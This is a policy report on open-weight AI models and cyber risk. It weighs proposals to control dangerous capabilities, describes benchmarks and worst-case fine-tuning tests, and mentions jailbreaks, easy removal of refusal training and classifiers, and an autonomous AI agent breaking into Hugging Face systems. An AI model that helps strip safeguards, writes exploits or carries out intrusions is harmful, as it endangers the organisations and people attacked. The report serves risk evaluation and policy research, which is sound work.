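# Open-weight AI and cyber risk: can dangerous capabilities be controlled without restricting whole models?

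## What is an open-weight model, and what can no longer be controlled after its release?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone can download the weights, run the model on their own machines and change it. A closed model stays on computers its developer controls, and people use it through a chat website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other programs send it requests.

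The distinction matters for computer security because a model that can write and repair software can also help someone break into it. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes the benefits of open weights as real but warns that releasing the weights of a highly cyber-capable model creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) argues for restricting particular dangerous abilities and leaving the rest of the model unrestricted. How far that can work depends on what a developer can still do once the weights are public.

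### Weights, fine-tuning and degrees of openness

Training software adjusts a model's billions or trillions of numbers, a little at a time, until the model predicts its training text well. The model's knowledge of subjects such as French grammar or network protocols is spread across those numbers. Its knowledge of hacking isn't stored in a separate section of the file, so a developer cannot simply delete it before releasing the model.

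The files vary widely in size. Artificial Analysis' *オープンウェイトモデルの比較*, a running comparison of open-weight models, lists Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, at 2.8 trillion parameters (here, the same as weights) and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B at 27 billion. At one byte per parameter, Kimi takes up 2.8 terabytes and needs data-centre hardware, while Qwen fits on one high-end graphics card.

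Users rarely train a model from scratch. Instead, they fine-tune an existing one, which means training it further on a smaller set of data to change what it does. A parcel company, for example, could fine-tune an open-weight model on its own support conversations to get an assistant that knows its delivery rules, for far less than the original training cost. The practice is very common. More than 170,000 models derive from Alibaba's Qwen family alone, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026), citing a survey by Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Fine-tuning can also undo parts of the developer's training, including the part that makes a model decline harmful requests.

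A model can be downloadable without being open source, though people often call any downloadable model "open source". The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* requires developers to release the model's parameters, the software that prepared the training data, the software that trained the model, and all the training data they can legally share. Hardly any well-known model meets that standard. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found that none came with the data recipe. Its example of full openness is a national model from a Swiss public consortium, which published the weights, data and training code.

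An attacker has little reason to care whether a model's training data is released, because the weights are enough to run and modify the model. De Gregorio therefore applies his analysis to models released with or without their training data. The data matters to researchers, because without it an outsider cannot check how much material about breaking into computers went into a model.

### Who publishes the strongest open-weight models

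Chinese companies publish most of them. The table shows the eight highest-scoring open-weight models that Artificial Analysis listed in late November 2026. Its index combines nine tests of office work, programming, scientific reasoning and factual knowledge, so it measures general ability, not hacking skill.

| Model | Developer | Country | Parameters | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | China | 2.8 trillion | 46 |
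| Hy4 | Tencent | China | 774 billion | 35 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | China | 552 billion | 33 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | China | 753 billion | 32 |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines | United States | 594 billion | 31 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Xiaomi | China | 1 trillion | 30 |
| Ling 3.1 Flash | InclusionAI | China | 560 billion | 30 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | France | 1.1 trillion | 26 |

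The order changes quickly. Moonshot and Mistral released the weights of their entries in the same week of November, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*, and Tencent followed with Hy4 on 20 November. The American companies Nvidia and Reflection also publish models, aimed at businesses that want to run them on their own servers, though these score lower on the index. On 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro still led the open-weight field and trailed Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5.2, according to figures from the engineer Sebastian Raschka in HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*. By Raschka's method, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched on its release day a closed model that had come out 64 days earlier. (The gap in hacking ability needs its own tests.)

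### Why people want open weights

Privacy is probably the easiest benefit to see. If the parcel company wants a closed model to look for security flaws in its website, it must send another firm its source code and, in effect, a list of its unrepaired weaknesses. It can keep both on its own servers if it uses an open-weight model. Banks can get a similar benefit from a small Nvidia model described by PYMNTS, which transcribes recorded calls on a single graphics chip, so customers' recordings stay on the bank's own premises. Some models don't even need an internet connection. Mozilla describes East African farmers who diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model that runs on their phones.

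Open models can also be cheaper than closed ones. 凤凰网 lists prices per million tokens of output (a token is a word or a piece of one) of $4.40 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $50 for Claude Fable 5, and says open models cost about a tenth as much as closed ones in some uses. A company that runs the model itself pays for hardware and staff instead. In a survey of 1,411 developers that Mozilla published, the most common complaint about open models was high infrastructure or computing costs, which 27% named. Open models were also put to real use in products 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, which Mozilla attributes to a lack of good tools rather than to the models' ability.

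A downloaded model also stays the same, which AISI calls a dependable base. A provider can change a closed model overnight or retire it, and a business that has built on it must then adapt. Stability may matter more than price to a hospital or public agency that has to re-test its systems after every change.

Researchers need a model's weights to trace how it arrives at an answer or to test whether fine-tuning removes its safety training. AISI's Model Transparency team relies on open weights for part of its work. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites DeepSeek's R1, whose release let independent researchers run safety studies on a model close to the best of its time. The paper also lists decentralisation of power as a benefit, since it leaves fewer of the decisions about who may use AI, and for what, to a handful of companies.

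Nearly all of these advantages exist because the developer is not involved in running the model. The developer cannot see the parcel company's requests, change its copy of the model or take it away, and the same is true when a criminal downloads the same file.

### How a cyberattack unfolds

Security specialists divide an attack into stages, though their schemes differ in detail. Four stages are enough to describe an attack on the parcel company.

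The attacker first tries to find out which of the company's computers can be reached from the internet, what software they run, and who works at the company. The attacker may then get in through a flaw in the software, a stolen password, or a message that persuades an employee to open a file (phishing). The first machine the attacker reaches is rarely the most useful one. The web server behind the tracking form, for example, may hold little of value, so the attacker searches it for passwords and connections that lead to other machines, and moves through the network until they reach something valuable, such as the customer database or the computers that run the sorting belts. Finally, the attacker does the harm, for example by copying the customers' addresses or by encrypting the company's files and demanding a ransom.

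Real attacks often return to earlier steps or skip some. AI can help attackers at several points. De Gregorio lists personalising phishing messages, writing malware (software built to do harm) faster, searching for flaws, and disguising malicious code so that defensive software misses it. Many of the individual actions in an attack are also legitimate work when other people do them. For example, the company's own administrator also lists which machines respond to connections from the internet.

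AISI measures the later stages on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising or testing attacks. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network with about 20 machines in four separate sections. An attack on it takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. The exercise starts at initial access to the network, so it tests little of the first stage. It also has no defenders who notice the intruder and respond, which makes the network easier to attack than that of a well-guarded company.

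### From vulnerability to exploit

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use. Suppose the program behind the parcel company's form sets aside memory for a twelve-character tracking number but never checks the length of what is entered. A longer entry overwrites the neighbouring memory, where the program keeps other data. The flaw might go unnoticed for years.

A proof of concept is a minimal input or procedure showing that a vulnerability is real and that someone can reach it. For example, a tester sets up a copy of the website and pastes a few hundred letters into the form, and the program crashes. That is enough to convince the company's programmers, who add a length check and paste in the same letters again to test the repair.

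An exploit uses the vulnerability to gain unauthorised access or control. In this example, the attacker has only crashed the server. To control it, they must work out what the surplus characters overwrite, choose characters that make the server run their instructions instead of stopping, and get past the protections in modern operating systems. This can take a specialist days or weeks, and many flaws that crash a program never give an attacker control of it.

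With other flaws, a proof of concept is almost the same as an exploit. Suppose the form shows the recipient's home address to anyone who types a valid parcel number. A tester who proves the flaw exists by looking up a stranger's parcel has also used it. A thief only has to repeat the lookup with many numbers. Any rule that permits proofs of concept and forbids exploits has to handle both kinds of flaw. Developers already try to separate proofs of concept from exploits. Tencent, for example, says it trained Hy4 on proofs of concept and repairs but left out data on exploitation, as IT之家 reported in *腾讯 Hy4 正式开源，混元 LLM 系列实现全量开放*.

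### What a closed developer can do, and why it ends

Suppose a criminal asks a closed model for a working exploit against the tracking form. The developer has several chances to intervene, all of which depend on the request passing through its computers.

A developer that hosts its own model can monitor how customers use it. A single question about memory errors could be homework, but a customer who asks about the parcel company's servers on Monday, its form on Tuesday and the wording of a ransom note on Wednesday leaves a pattern in the records. Some developers also check who their customers are before granting access. A downloaded model runs on a machine that doesn't need to contact the developer, so the developer receives no record of its use. De Gregorio adds that tracing an attack back to a particular model becomes harder, because the user can switch off a watermark, a hidden pattern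 that marks text as a model's output.

The developer can also place classifiers around the model. These are separate programs, often smaller AI models, that read each request and answer and block the dangerous ones. The model can run without them. A developer can publish its classifiers with an open-weight model, and a conscientious company may well install them, but Casper and colleagues say that anyone who has the model can trivially disable them.

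The developer of a closed model can limit the number of requests an account makes and ban a criminal who misuses the model. The criminal may open another account under a false name, but that takes time and risks detection. Someone with a copy of the weights can run the model without an account, so the developer cannot ban them or limit their requests.

Safeguards also need repair, because users keep finding jailbreaks, phrasings that get a model to answer what it would normally decline, in both open and closed models. When a closed developer learns of one, it can change the model or its filters, and every customer gets the new version with their next request. The developer of an open-weight model can only publish an improved version alongside the old one. The criminal has every reason to keep using the old file, even if the parcel company switches.

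Withdrawal is the last resort, but a developer cannot fully withdraw a model once its weights are public. Casper and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then went back to the earlier version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done the same with its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which had more than three million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. Deleting the developer's own download page makes a model harder to find, but copies remain elsewhere. Tencent, for example, put the Hy4 weights on four platforms on the same day.

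Companies that host open-weight models can still control some of their use. Many users never download the models and instead rent access from a host, which can keep records, filter requests and close accounts much as a closed developer does. Artificial Analysis lists 19 hosts for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 29 for GLM-5.3. A customer turned away by one host can try another, or rent computing power and load the weights directly. Hosts probably have the most influence over the use of the largest models, which few criminals could run at home. That influence shrinks as smaller models improve. In Mozilla's comparison, the best model that fits on a single server scored ten points below the overall leader, and the best that fits on a single graphics chip scored 23 points below.

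Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, is one safeguard that remains after release because it changes the weights themselves, although AISI notes that people who hold the weights can often reverse it easily. Otherwise, the developer influences the model through decisions made before publication: what the model learns from, how hard its safeguards are to remove, which tests it has to pass, and whether a limited group tries it first. A closed developer can correct a mistake in these decisions the following week, whereas an open-weight developer cannot change copies that people have already downloaded.

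## What is the case for controlling capabilities instead of whole models?

A developer can keep a dangerous ability away from criminals by not publishing the model, but this also keeps the model from parcel companies, hospitals and safety researchers who want it for other purposes. In May 2025, De Gregorio proposed restricting only the dangerous abilities so that others could still use the model.

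### De Gregorio's argument

Sophisticated attacks used to require the skill, staff and time of a state or a large company. Criminals have since made them easier by selling each other phishing kits and ransomware, and De Gregorio begins his argument by predicting that open-weight models will make them easier still. People with basic technical knowledge could try attacks they couldn't before, criminal groups could run more attacks at lower cost, and state hackers could work faster. All three could also fine-tune a model for phishing. As evidence of the attack knowledge in such models, he cites DeepSeek's R1, which scored over 90% on a multiple-choice test from the OCCULT project.

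De Gregorio also argues that much regulation, including parts of the EU's AI Act, suits developers that still run their own models. Duties to monitor misuse or watermark outputs achieve little once other people run the model. Broad liability for what strangers do with modified copies would burden open-weight developers most, because they can neither see the misuse nor stop it. He concludes that such laws favour closed models even if they don't mention openness.

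He therefore wants restrictions to be "the exception, targeted, proportionate, and intentional". Regulators would act on a high-risk ability only after rigorous tests had shown it. His example is consistent success at automatically writing exploits for critical vulnerabilities. A model would fit that description if it could repeatedly use the missing length check in the program behind the parcel company's form to take control of the server without human help. Crashing the server wouldn't be enough. De Gregorio doesn't say how often a model must succeed to count as consistent. He leaves the tests to public bodies, which he thinks need far more money for the work.

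Regulating models by their size, or by the computing power used to train them, can restrict the wrong ones. De Gregorio accepts computing power as a rough guide but warns that it can catch inefficient, harmless models and miss efficient, dangerous ones. NTIA's *Recommendations*, part of a 2024 report on open-weight models by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, gives an example involving size. A presidential order had described the models of concern as having tens of billions of parameters. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion, did not fit that description, but on several benchmarks it beat the older Llama 2 70B, which did.

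De Gregorio's main measures are these:

| Measure | What it would involve |
|---|---|
| Capability-specific release controls | Limits on release when tests show a particular high-risk ability |
| Tiered access | Public core weights, with identity checks or licences for sensitive components or for fine-tuning related to attacks |
| Partly locked functions | Extra steps or a key to reach the riskiest functions |
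| Labelling | A statement from the developer of the attack abilities and limits that pre-release tests found |
| Safe harbours | Protection from liability, tax credits or grants for developers who test, document and release models responsibly |
| Rules on downstream use | Regulation aimed mainly at how organisations use AI in fields such as finance, health care and infrastructure |

These proposals are mostly sketches. De Gregorio calls tiered access "technically challenging" and asks only that people investigate it. He also acknowledges that his paper contains no new data and depends on other people's evaluations being sound.

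### Four meanings of "controlling a capability"

People use "controlling capabilities" to mean at least four things, which differ in what the public can download. Suppose a developer has trained a model that writes working exploits for forms like the parcel company's.

A developer could tie its release decision to a test, which would not itself change the model. The developer chooses a test result in advance, called a capability threshold, and a model that reaches it gets extra safeguards, a delay or no public release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written by the safety organisation Concordia AI with the model developer Z.ai, describes such a system. Under it, a developer fully releases models in the green zone, restricts or stages the release of those in the yellow zone, and suspends the release of those in the red zone. The thresholds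 would be lower for open-weight models than for closed ones, because a closed model's developer can reduce some of the risk with filters and account checks.

Removal changes the model itself. The developer leaves material on exploits out of the training data, or alters the trained model so that it can no longer write exploits. If this works, everyone can download the model without getting a tool for writing exploits. Removal comes closest to what De Gregorio promises.

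Gated access keeps a capability but lets only approved people use it. A company could publish a general model and keep a version with stronger hacking skills for vetted security testers. It could also share the whole model's weights selectively, as *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes for the most capable systems. The proposal is modelled on the UK Biobank, a store of medical data that researchers must apply to use. Credentialed researchers would download the weights under security rules, while others would use the model in a sandbox, a closed environment that doesn't release the weights. The weakness of gated access is that if a single approved user posts the weights online, anyone can get them. Partly locked functions probably have the same weakness, since one person with the key could publish an unlocked copy.

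Finally, a government could leave the model alone and pursue people who misuse it. Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* calls this regulating "conduct, not code". It argues that weights cross borders and change hands so easily that a ban's scope would be unclear. For example, it questions how a US ban on Chinese models would apply to one that an American start-up has improved, or to a version that someone later hosts in Europe. Rules on use avoid that problem and don't require anyone to be able to test a model, but they depend on catching the attacker, which De Gregorio himself expects open weights to make harder. Licence terms have the same weakness. Özcan and colleagues cite reports that Chinese researchers used Meta's Llama for military work although the licence forbade it.

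Rules on use can also cover a potential victim's defences. NTIA expected that in many cases the most effective way to reduce risk would lie downstream of the model weights, such as in better filters for phishing emails. Such a filter helps the recipient whichever model wrote the email.

### The weights come as one package

The main objection to De Gregorio's proposal is that a rule aimed only at exploit writing still restricts the whole model when the weights are open, unless the developer can first remove that skill. If testers find that a model writes exploits well enough to cross the threshold, a closed developer can block requests for exploits and still let the model answer questions about delivery rules. An open-weight developer has one set of weights, in which the skill of writing an exploit is mixed up with the skill of writing the missing length check. Publishing the weights gives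 everyone a model that can write exploits, while withholding them also deprives the parcel company of its support assistant and translator.

Tse and colleagues reach a similar point by looking at users. They distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced organisations, and observe that one release reaches all of them at once, "with no mechanism to admit some actors and exclude others". A professional team can also strip out the safeguards and post the result, which an ordinary user only has to download. In the zones that Tse and colleagues propose, a developer may have to add safeguards during training, but the final decision is about releasing the whole model.

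The objection applies most strongly to the first row of De Gregorio's table. He proposes capability-specific controls "instead of restricting entire models", but limiting the release of an open-weight model restricts the entire model. A way to limit an ability inside the weights would answer the objection, but he mentions that only as a subject for future research.

Even so, a threshold is much narrower than a ban on open weights. Models below it can still be released openly, including nearly all the small ones that businesses fine-tune for routine work. A developer whose model fails also learns what to change before trying again. This advantage may shrink, though. Models become better at writing exploits partly because they become better at programming, so a fixed threshold could eventually restrict every leading model. Özcan and colleagues similarly ask whether some models will eventually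 be too capable for any safe form of open release, and accept that most of the world might then go without them.

A threshold also doesn't account for which other models attackers can get. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, calls it "a coherent trigger but an incomplete rule", because two equally capable models can deserve different treatment. If similar models are easy to find, withholding another delays few attackers and may delay defenders for longer.

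Commey's formula for this assumes that a group finds an adequate substitute at a steady rate of *λ* per year while the developer withholds the model. The chance that the group still has none after *t* years is *e*<sup>−*λt*</sup>. If *q* is the model's usefulness to the group, releasing the model at the start adds *q* × *e*<sup>−*λt*</sup> to the group's expected ability after *t* years. Commey's baseline uses a rate of 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders. After one year, the attackers would have about a 39% chance of still lacking a substitute and the defenders about a 50% chance, so releasing a model equally useful to both would add more to the defenders' ability. Opportunistic criminals, however, have hardly any other route to such a model, so they would gain nearly its full usefulness.

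The rates are illustrative, because nobody has measured how long each group takes. When Commey varied them together with the other assumptions, each of four policies, from controlled access to nearly unrestricted release, came out best in some cases. So the formula doesn't settle what a regulator should do with a model that crosses the threshold, but it shows which facts the regulator would need besides the test score.

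### Three conditions for the argument to work

De Gregorio's one available answer to the objection is to remove the dangerous ability and publish the rest of the model. That works only if the ability can be measured, can be separated from legitimate abilities, and stays removed.

Controlling a dangerous capability starts with measuring it, because a developer must know before release whether the model has it. A false alarm deprives the public of a useful model, while a missed capability stays in circulation permanently. The test also has to cover more than the model as released. Tse and colleagues would test what a well-resourced attacker could get the model to do by fine-tuning it, since ordinary question-and-answer tests show only the minimum it can do. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, add that offensive capability is a property of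 the model, the tools around it and the test procedure together, so a score for the model alone can mislead.

Separability concerns whether a model is still useful to defenders after exploit writing is removed. The parcel company's programmers want a model that notices the missing length check, proves that the flaw is real and writes the repair. If the model can no longer do these things, the rule harms defenders too. Commey describes a related case. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into systems at Hugging Face, and the company's staff tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions with closed commercial models. The models' safeguards blocked the material because it contained real attack commands, so the staff finished the job with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that they ran on their own machines. The case shows that an attacker's request and an investigator's can look alike.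 It doesn't prove that removing a capability from the weights would cause the same problem, because these safeguards were filters and refusals, which respond to the content of a request.

Durability means that the ability stays gone when other people have the weights. Refusal training doesn't meet this condition, because a model that refuses to write an exploit may still be able to write one. Tse and colleagues are more hopeful about keeping the relevant knowledge out of training, since nobody can reactivate a capability that was never there. Even then, a user can supply the missing knowledge in a document or train the model on new examples. Removal is therefore durable enough if restoring the ability takes an attacker about as much time, data and computing power as getting it somewhere else.

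The four kinds of control need different conditions. Removal needs all three. A threshold needs only a good measurement, if everyone accepts that failing the test may keep the whole model off the market. A gate around one component needs both a good measurement and separability, and it works only until someone leaks the component. Rules on use need none of the three because they don't alter or restrict the model. If removal turns out to be impossible, governments can still act on test results and prosecute attackers, but the model can't be published without the dangerous capability.

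### How much evidence, and from whom?

Much of the policy dispute is about who has to prove what before a developer publishes a model's weights. NTIA's *Policy Approaches*, written in 2024, compared restricting some weights, monitoring the field while building the means to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. The agency chose monitoring. It found too little evidence about marginal risk to justify restrictions at that time or to rule them out for the future. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what attackers could already do. Under the monitoring approach, the government would list specific risks and set warning signs, a threshold and a prepared response for each.

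NTIA also saw that timing mattered, because closed models usually gain an ability before open-weight ones do. It called this interval the "policymaking runway". Restrictions work best then, because once open-weight models have the ability, it may be impossible to remove it from circulation. The agency admitted that the US government could not yet monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively. Its finding about the evidence describes the models of 2024 and can't settle the question for those of 2026. But a threshold that triggers a response is still close to what De Gregorio wants.

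The dispute intensified again in July 2026, after Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Shepard and Eastland reported in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that US officials were considering how to respond to the Chinese open-weight model, which rivalled the best American ones. On 24 July Nvidia published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), with 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face and the security company CrowdStrike. By 3 August, Microsoft's copy of the letter listed more than 270 companies and organisations, with OpenAI, Google and Amazon among the additions.

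The signatories concede that developers lose control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models comparable to the attackers', that many outside teams can find and repair flaws in open models, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They want policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and favour protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That last phrase may include dangers that testers demonstrate before release, in which case their position is close to De Gregorio's. But if it means harm that has already happened, the protections would come too late to keep the weights from whoever caused it.

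Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which had not signed, replied on 27 July. He opposed a ban on open weights and called models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that banning American companies from using Chinese models would do nothing to prevent misuse, because legitimate American companies are unlikely to be the ones misusing them. He instead called for mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks, with an exemption for less capable ones. He also wanted tighter controls on chips and on copying models through their outputs. The tests should show whether open weights add to the risk and whether the risk can be reduced. He cited early research on models with removable modules as one promising way to reduce it.

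Amodei also disputed the signatories' claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He thought it at least as likely to help attackers more, and gave the example of a biological virus that an attacker could quickly turn into a weapon while a defence took years. The example is weak evidence about hacking, because programmers can sometimes fix a software flaw within hours. Mandatory testing would still restrict whole models if a failed test meant that the weights had to stay private.

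Anthropic's critics see a motive in its sale of access to closed models. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI "czar", and others say that scrutiny of open models could become regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest companies from competitors, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). In August Sacks added that an agency for testing AI would create long queues for approval and handicap the United States against China (Fortune, 2026). The motive doesn't make the proposal wrong, but long queues would be a serious practical problem. Small developers can't wait as long as large ones, so an exemption for less capable models matters a great deal.

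Tests could also be part of a bargain that produces more open models. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes exempting leading American developers from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on security. In return, the developers would publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation.

*Beyond the Binary*, by Özcan and colleagues, places the burden of proof on the developer. It would allow a model to be released openly only when there is credible evidence that its risks can be managed, whereas De Gregorio would leave a model unrestricted unless tests reveal a dangerous ability. The difference matters most when the tests are inconclusive, which may be often. De Gregorio's rule would then let the developer publish the model, while the rule in *Beyond the Binary* would require the developer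 to wait or limit access to approved users. Özcan and colleagues say that a model that can't be released safely must not be released at all.

Any such threshold binds only the developers who apply it. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed Claude Opus 4 might help someone make biological or chemical weapons. The same year, DeepSeek published an updated R1 that, according to Özcan and colleagues, scored higher on general benchmarks, though they note that those benchmarks don't measure the weapons risk. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global, and include China, to be effective. He thinks this may be possible because China also has an interest in preventing biological weapons made with AI. An agreement on hacking abilities would probably be harder to reach, because states break into each other's networks all the time.

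## How can dangerous cyber capabilities be measured before release?

To follow De Gregorio's rule, a developer has to find out before publishing the weights whether the model could take over a server like the parcel company's. Evaluators can't attack a real company, so they test the model on exam questions, hacking puzzles, known software flaws and simulated networks. Each of these tests covers only part of an attack.

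### From exam questions to simulated networks

The easiest way to measure a model's cyber capabilities is to test its knowledge. In *OCCULT*, Kouremetis, Dotter and colleagues (2025) describe a testing framework from MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that works for the US government. One of the framework's benchmarks is a set of multiple-choice questions about attackers' methods. DeepSeek-R1 was the first model the researchers found that answered over 90% of the questions correctly. The security news site GBHackers (2025) reports that it scored 91.8% on 183 questions, and that the test varies details in the questions so that a model can't simply recite memorised answers.

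This is weak evidence that R1 could carry out an attack. A multiple-choice test includes the right answer among the options, but someone attacking the parcel company's tracking form has to work out which surplus characters will take control of the program, try them, read the error and try again. Meta's Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's GPT-4o also came close to R1's score, so the test barely distinguished between the leading models of the time.

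OCCULT's other two benchmarks are closer to real work. In one, models look for attack routes in synthetic data about a company's accounts. Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B got 60% on the simple tasks and did worse on the complex ones. In the other, models act inside a simulated network, where Llama 3.1 70B reached its goals in 8 steps and a random agent took 130. But these results are for other models, so they don't show how much of its knowledge R1 could have used. De Gregorio concedes that multiple-choice tests have limitations.

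Capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks require the model to do some hacking. Evaluators hide a string of characters, the flag, behind a weakness in a program or machine, and the model passes if it retrieves the flag. AISI uses 70 narrow tasks, some of them CTF-like. The easiest 18 are for people with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest 8 are for specialists with ten or more years of experience. Scoring is quick and objective. However, a CTF task always has a solution, whereas a real target may have no usable flaw.

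These tasks also quickly become too easy for models. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% on a CTF test in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). *CyScenarioBench*, by the security-testing company Irregular, warns that existing benchmarks are becoming saturated, meaning the best models score too high for the results to reveal much about the danger. It also says that isolated tasks leave out the uncertainty of a real campaign, in which each step depends on earlier ones.

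Two benchmarks focus on the step from vulnerability to exploit. In CyberGym, a model gets the source code of a real program and a description of a known flaw, and must produce an input that triggers the flaw. This input is a proof of concept, like the few hundred letters that crash the parcel company's server. ExploitBench requires the complete exploit, according to CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so it is closer to De Gregorio's example of a dangerous ability. Neither benchmark requires the model to discover the flaw, which may be the slowest part of the job.

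Cyber ranges such as AISI's "The Last Ones" test whether a model can link many steps into one attack. If the model stops halfway, the result doesn't show why. AISI notes that the model may have lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. Better general planning could fix the second problem without any new knowledge of hacking.

Ranges can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. AISI's ranges had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, so a model could try thousands of passwords freely. A well-run company might lock such an attacker out within minutes. *StealthBench* (2026) identifies this as a general gap in benchmarks, which measure what an agent achieves but not how well it avoids detection. MITRE's engineers explained in Infosecurity Magazine's *MITRE* that their team has started to look at the traces an agent leaves on the network.

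The tests miss different things, so it makes sense to combine them. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) describes how Amazon tested one of its models using knowledge questions, CTF tasks and attacks by human experts in realistic environments.

### Where AI makes an attack cheaper

Even a good set of scores doesn't show a regulator how much easier an attack has become. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) start from the resources an attack requires. They argue that the main danger is a sharp drop in the resources needed for stages that used to take rare skill or a lot of time.

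Suppose an attack on the parcel company takes 25 days of work, 20 of them spent on the exploit. A model that halves the time spent on the exploit saves 10 days, while one that halves the time for everything else saves 2.5. The larger saving may bring the attack within reach of a group that previously lacked the resources for it. Because the exploit takes most of the time, a test of exploit writing is the most informative one for this attack, though it would be nearly irrelevant to a phishing campaign.

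Researchers at Google DeepMind examined more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and chose seven typical kinds of attack, including phishing, malware and the use of previously unknown flaws. They then used records of past breaches and experts' cost estimates to find which stages of these attacks are expensive. For each expensive stage, they propose measuring how long a model takes, how often it succeeds, how much skill its user still needs, and whether it can repeat the work against many targets. An evaluator would then combine the results to estimate how much the model cuts attackers' costs.

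They tried out the approach on an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash with 50 unpublished challenges. It solved 11, including only one of the 12 hardest. The results by skill were uneven:

| Skill | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Avoiding detection and attribution | 40% |
| Developing malware | 30% |
| Gathering information | 11% |
| Exploiting vulnerabilities | 6% |

Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the model could help attackers work faster and attack more targets, but wouldn't give them breakthrough abilities. They also found that most testing focused on exploitation and neglected evasion, where this model did best. A rule that covered only exploit writing would not have covered the model's evasion abilities.

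The scores are now of historical interest, since the model dates from December 2024 and could issue only 30 commands per challenge. The method is less dated, but its last step, converting success rates into savings, is still rough. A 40% success rate does not mean a 40% saving, and the researchers acknowledge that estimating the cost of each stage is subjective.

### Testing the model an attacker could make

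All these tests can underestimate a model if evaluators don't put enough effort into elicitation, which means bringing out its full ability with better prompts, tools, extra training or more computing power. The developer of a closed model can reasonably test what customers will get from the finished service, with its filters in place. That test is nearly useless for an open-weight model, because an attacker doesn't have to use the published version.

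Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. Tse and colleagues want developers to test for such tampering, and cite evidence that the gap in dangerous ability between a model with safeguards and one without them grows with model size. If so, refusals are especially poor evidence of safety in very large models.

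OpenAI ran a test of this kind before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, imagined an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of a million dollars or more. This attacker couldn't build a comparable model from scratch but could train a finished one further. The researchers then played the attacker, trying to remove gpt-oss's refusals and make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

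With its refusals removed, the model declined almost no unsafe requests and kept its general ability. The change made no difference to its hacking scores, because the original model had never refused the hacking tests.

Attempts to make gpt-oss better at hacking mostly failed. Its score on professional-level capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks rose slightly, but within the margin of error. No version beat o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" level of cyber risk. On five simulated networks, every model scored 0% unless the testers gave it hints. Most failures occurred because the model misjudged how long commands would take, struggled with its tools or abandoned promising approaches too early, and had little to do with security knowledge.

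Wallace and colleagues also estimated that the model would need about 367 attempts per task to solve 75% of the professional-level tasks at least once. An attacker could make that many attempts while searching a copy of some software for flaws at home, but hundreds of failed attempts against a live server would probably attract attention.

They judged the added risk of release to be small, and the results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. The evidence for that judgement is less complete for hacking, because the biology tests compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models, whereas the hacking tests compared it only with o3, a closed model. The study therefore shows that gpt-oss was no better at hacking than o3, but not how much it added to the open-weight models that attackers could already download. The researchers also list reasons why they may have underestimated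 its ability, such as limited training material and simple tools.

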